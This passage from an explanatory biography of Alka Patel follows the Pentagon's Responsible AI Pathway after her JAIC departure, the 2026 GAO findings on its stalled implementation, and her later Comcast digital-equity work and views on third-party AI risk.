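Patel left the JAIC on October 1, 2021, after about 20 months, and announced her departure on LinkedIn that day. She wrote that as a child of immigrants she had never imagined serving in the federal government, let alone in such a critical role at the Defense Department. MeriTalk quoted her as saying she had concentrated on the "workplace, acquisition, policy, and international dialogues". She added that there was "still much more to do".

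Neither MeriTalk nor FedScoop reported a reason for her departure, though she mentioned moving back to Pittsburgh. She probably had her next job already, because Kersting dates her appointment at Comcast to September in *One Mic Stand*, an interview for the Pittsburgh Technology Council. Patel posted about the job in mid-October, when it was still unclear who would replace her at the JAIC, according to FedScoop's *Former Department of Defense head of AI ethics joins Comcast*.

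### The delayed guidance

The department still had no final guide to applying its AI principles when Patel left. In late summer 2020, the JAIC planned to issue the guide by about February 2021, and in January 2021 it was still promising to do so. The February 2020 deadline in FedScoop's *JAIC completes draft of AI ethics implementation guidance* is almost certainly an error for February 2021, since the department only adopted the principles in February 2020.

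Hicks then gave the council until October 23, 2021, to complete it. The JAIC briefed her on a draft, apparently in late August, about on time, and a spokesman said the final version would be on schedule too. The department released the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway on June 22, 2022, according to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022). That was eight months after Hicks's deadline, about 16 months after the JAIC's original one, and almost nine months after Patel's departure.

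Hicks's deadline was for the council to finish the text, not for the department to publish it, so review may have taken up some of the last eight months. The department was also replacing the JAIC with a new office at the time, which probably added to the delay.

### What the Pathway continued

The Pathway is a 47-page plan for building the principles into the design, development and use of AI. It groups 64 "lines of effort", or assigned tasks, under Hicks's six tenets, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

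Several parts of the plan continue work that began under Patel. The plan includes developing tools and processes for each stage of an AI system's life, which her team had started to do with its model card and planned risk tools. The armed services and other parts of the department also had to appoint or hire Responsible AI leads, one of the first tasks they completed. Patel's subcommittee had already brought together people from those organizations, but the new leads had a defined job in carrying out the plan.

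The division of labor is also close to the one Patel had wanted. Under the Pathway, a central office issues guidance and policy, while the services and agencies carry out the tasks with their own people and money. A service can therefore neglect the work when money is short.

The Pathway's premise is that people adopt AI faster when they trust it, so careful work should speed up adoption. This goes further than Patel's assurance that ethics was not meant to slow the department down.

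None of this shows that Patel wrote any particular passage of the Pathway. FedScoop reported that she had focused on draft guidance, but a council of members from across the department was responsible for the document and had many months to revise it after she left.

### The JAIC's successor

The JAIC ended soon after Patel left. On December 8, 2021, Hicks created the position of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), whose office would replace the center. The office opened on February 1, 2022, with John Sherman as acting chief, according to the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). Hicks also put the new chief in charge of the Defense Digital Service and aligned the department's chief data officer with the new office.

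The change strengthened Responsible AI's position at first, because the CDAO led the department's policy on data and AI and reported directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025, however, the department moved the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, so the CDAO no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary.

### Responsible AI in 2026

The five principles formally remain in place. In October 2026 GAO described Responsible AI as the department's way of implementing them. The Department of Defense's *Pathway to AI Readiness*, an undated guide on the CDAO's website, has offices assess whether their AI systems follow the principles and whether the offices are making good use of a Responsible AI toolkit.

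But the department's leaders now mean something different by "Responsible AI". In January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy for an "AI first" military, under which the term means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Usage policies are the rules that AI companies set for their customers, which might forbid work on certain weapons, for example. Patel had wanted to assure companies that the military would use their products responsibly, but Hegseth's approach leaves them to rely on the law for that assurance.

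Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy does not mention the ethical use of AI and treats AI responsibility with suspicion. Hegseth also disagrees with the Pathway's premise that care speeds adoption. In a speech that January, he said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

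The work had begun to falter before the new strategy. The council that Hicks set up in 2021 did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the GAO report by the news site Bot Mutiny. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that during those months they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped with. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again. As of April 2026, 29 of the Pathway's 64 tasks were incomplete.

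Staffing is a problem too. Patel started with a team of two. In 2023 the department authorized ten Responsible AI positions in the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist, a hire Shanahan had first promised four years earlier. Only three of the ten were filled in February 2026, and CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the latest reorganization.

GAO also asked officials in ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Nine of the ten organizations had set up bodies to oversee AI or taken steps to do so, and most of the projects had at least begun to follow Hicks's tenets. But four officials told GAO that their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets, according to NPR. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems once they were in use.

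These answers are examples and do not measure the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, so their teams may still change the requirements or plan for monitoring. Still, the officials were describing their own projects and had little reason to make them look worse.

The tenets are not binding rules, which is part of the difficulty. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, adding that it was not a department instruction. Five years after Hicks's memorandum, a project can still skip monitoring without breaking any rule, so Patel's preference for flexible guidance is harder to defend. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had done neither by October 22.

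### Comcast and internet access

At Comcast, Patel became vice president of government and external affairs for the Keystone Region, which covers western, central and northeastern Pennsylvania and nearby parts of Ohio, West Virginia and Maryland. She led a team that dealt with local, state and federal officials and with nonprofits, and she oversaw the company's community investment in the region.

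Funk described the job's main aim as digital equity, meaning that everyone can make full use of the internet. One project was Lift Zones, community centers where Comcast installed free Wi-Fi. Patel told Funk that during the pandemic some children had to go to McDonald's to get online for their homework. By September 2022 the company had set up more than 1,250 Lift Zones across the country, including 37 in Allegheny County, which contains Pittsburgh. It was also spending its own money to extend its network into remote areas.

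Another of her main tasks was telling people about the Affordable Connectivity Program, a federal subsidy for low-income households' internet bills. Only 13.1 million of the 48 million Americans who qualified had signed up by July 2022. Patel said many didn't know the money was available. Comcast took part in the program, so the outreach helped both its business and its customers.

Patel connected this work to her previous job. "I can't really continue to talk about emerging tech unless our communities are connected," she told Funk, calling this "another reason" she had joined Comcast. Her example was telemedicine, which could help a parent who has no child care or can't get to a clinic, but only if the family is online.

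After working at the Pentagon on whether AI was safe and fair enough to use, Patel worked at Comcast on who could benefit from technology. This was closer to her earlier work with the Partnership to Advance Responsible Technology in Pittsburgh. People without an internet connection have little chance to use new services or learn how they work, though having one doesn't protect them from biased or unreliable systems.

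### Responsible AI outside government

Patel stayed somewhat involved in AI policy while she worked at Comcast. According to Comcast, by 2023 she was on the board of the Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit that promotes responsible AI practices and has companies among its members. The institute's *Alka Patel* page doesn't give her role or dates of service, so it is unclear when she joined the board or whether she is still on it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Diversity in National Security Network named her one of 50 top national security and foreign affairs leaders of 2022.

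She explained her views most fully on an expert panel that MIT Sloan Management Review ran with Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The organizers asked 18 experts whether companies' Responsible AI programs effectively address the risks of AI tools built by third parties. Half agreed or strongly agreed, according to the Review's *Responsible AI at Risk*, but Patel strongly disagreed.

The article is undated but must be from the first half of 2023. It mentions a report from the previous year, which MIT Sloan Management Review's *Building Robust RAI Programs as Third-Party AI Tools Proliferate* dates to September 19, 2022. The article also came at the start of a research project whose survey results were published on June 20, 2023.

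Patel's first reason was that most programs were still new. She told MIT Sloan Management Review that they depend on a company's structure, policies, expertise, staff and money, which are rarely all at the same stage. For example, a company might write a good AI policy before it has anyone who can test a supplier's model.

She was also concerned about interoperability, as she had been at the Pentagon. A supplier and its customer may both have tools, documents and oversight for the same problem, but these may work differently in practice. If both test a model for bias but use different standards, for instance, the customer learns little from the supplier's assurance that the model passed until the two reconcile their methods.

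Her last point was that a buyer who has approved and installed a tool has to keep evaluating and updating it, because technology, regulations and companies' own programs change.

The experts were less divided than the vote suggests, because some answered according to what programs should do and others according to what they actually did. Philip Dawson of the company Armilla AI agreed with the statement but said that many companies do not properly assess the AI they buy, which is close to Patel's position. Her vote is the better answer to the question as worded, because a program that should deal with a risk may not be doing so.

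BCG (2023) reported that, in the survey of 1,240 people, 53% of organizations used only third-party AI tools and that such tools accounted for 55% of AI failures. Because more than half of organizations used nothing else, third-party tools would account for a large share of failures even if they were no less reliable than tools built in-house.

The Pentagon has since had the kind of trouble Patel described. Bot Mutiny reports that in the 2026 GAO survey, Air Force officials said they did not have enough information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models. A buyer in that position can test what a model does but can't easily check the supplier's account of how it was built.

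The latest dated source that places Patel at Comcast is also from 2023, when the company announced that Girl Scouts Western Pennsylvania had named her one of its 13 Women of Distinction. The announcement gave her title as vice president for the Keystone Region. Whether she still has the job in late 2026 is unconfirmed.
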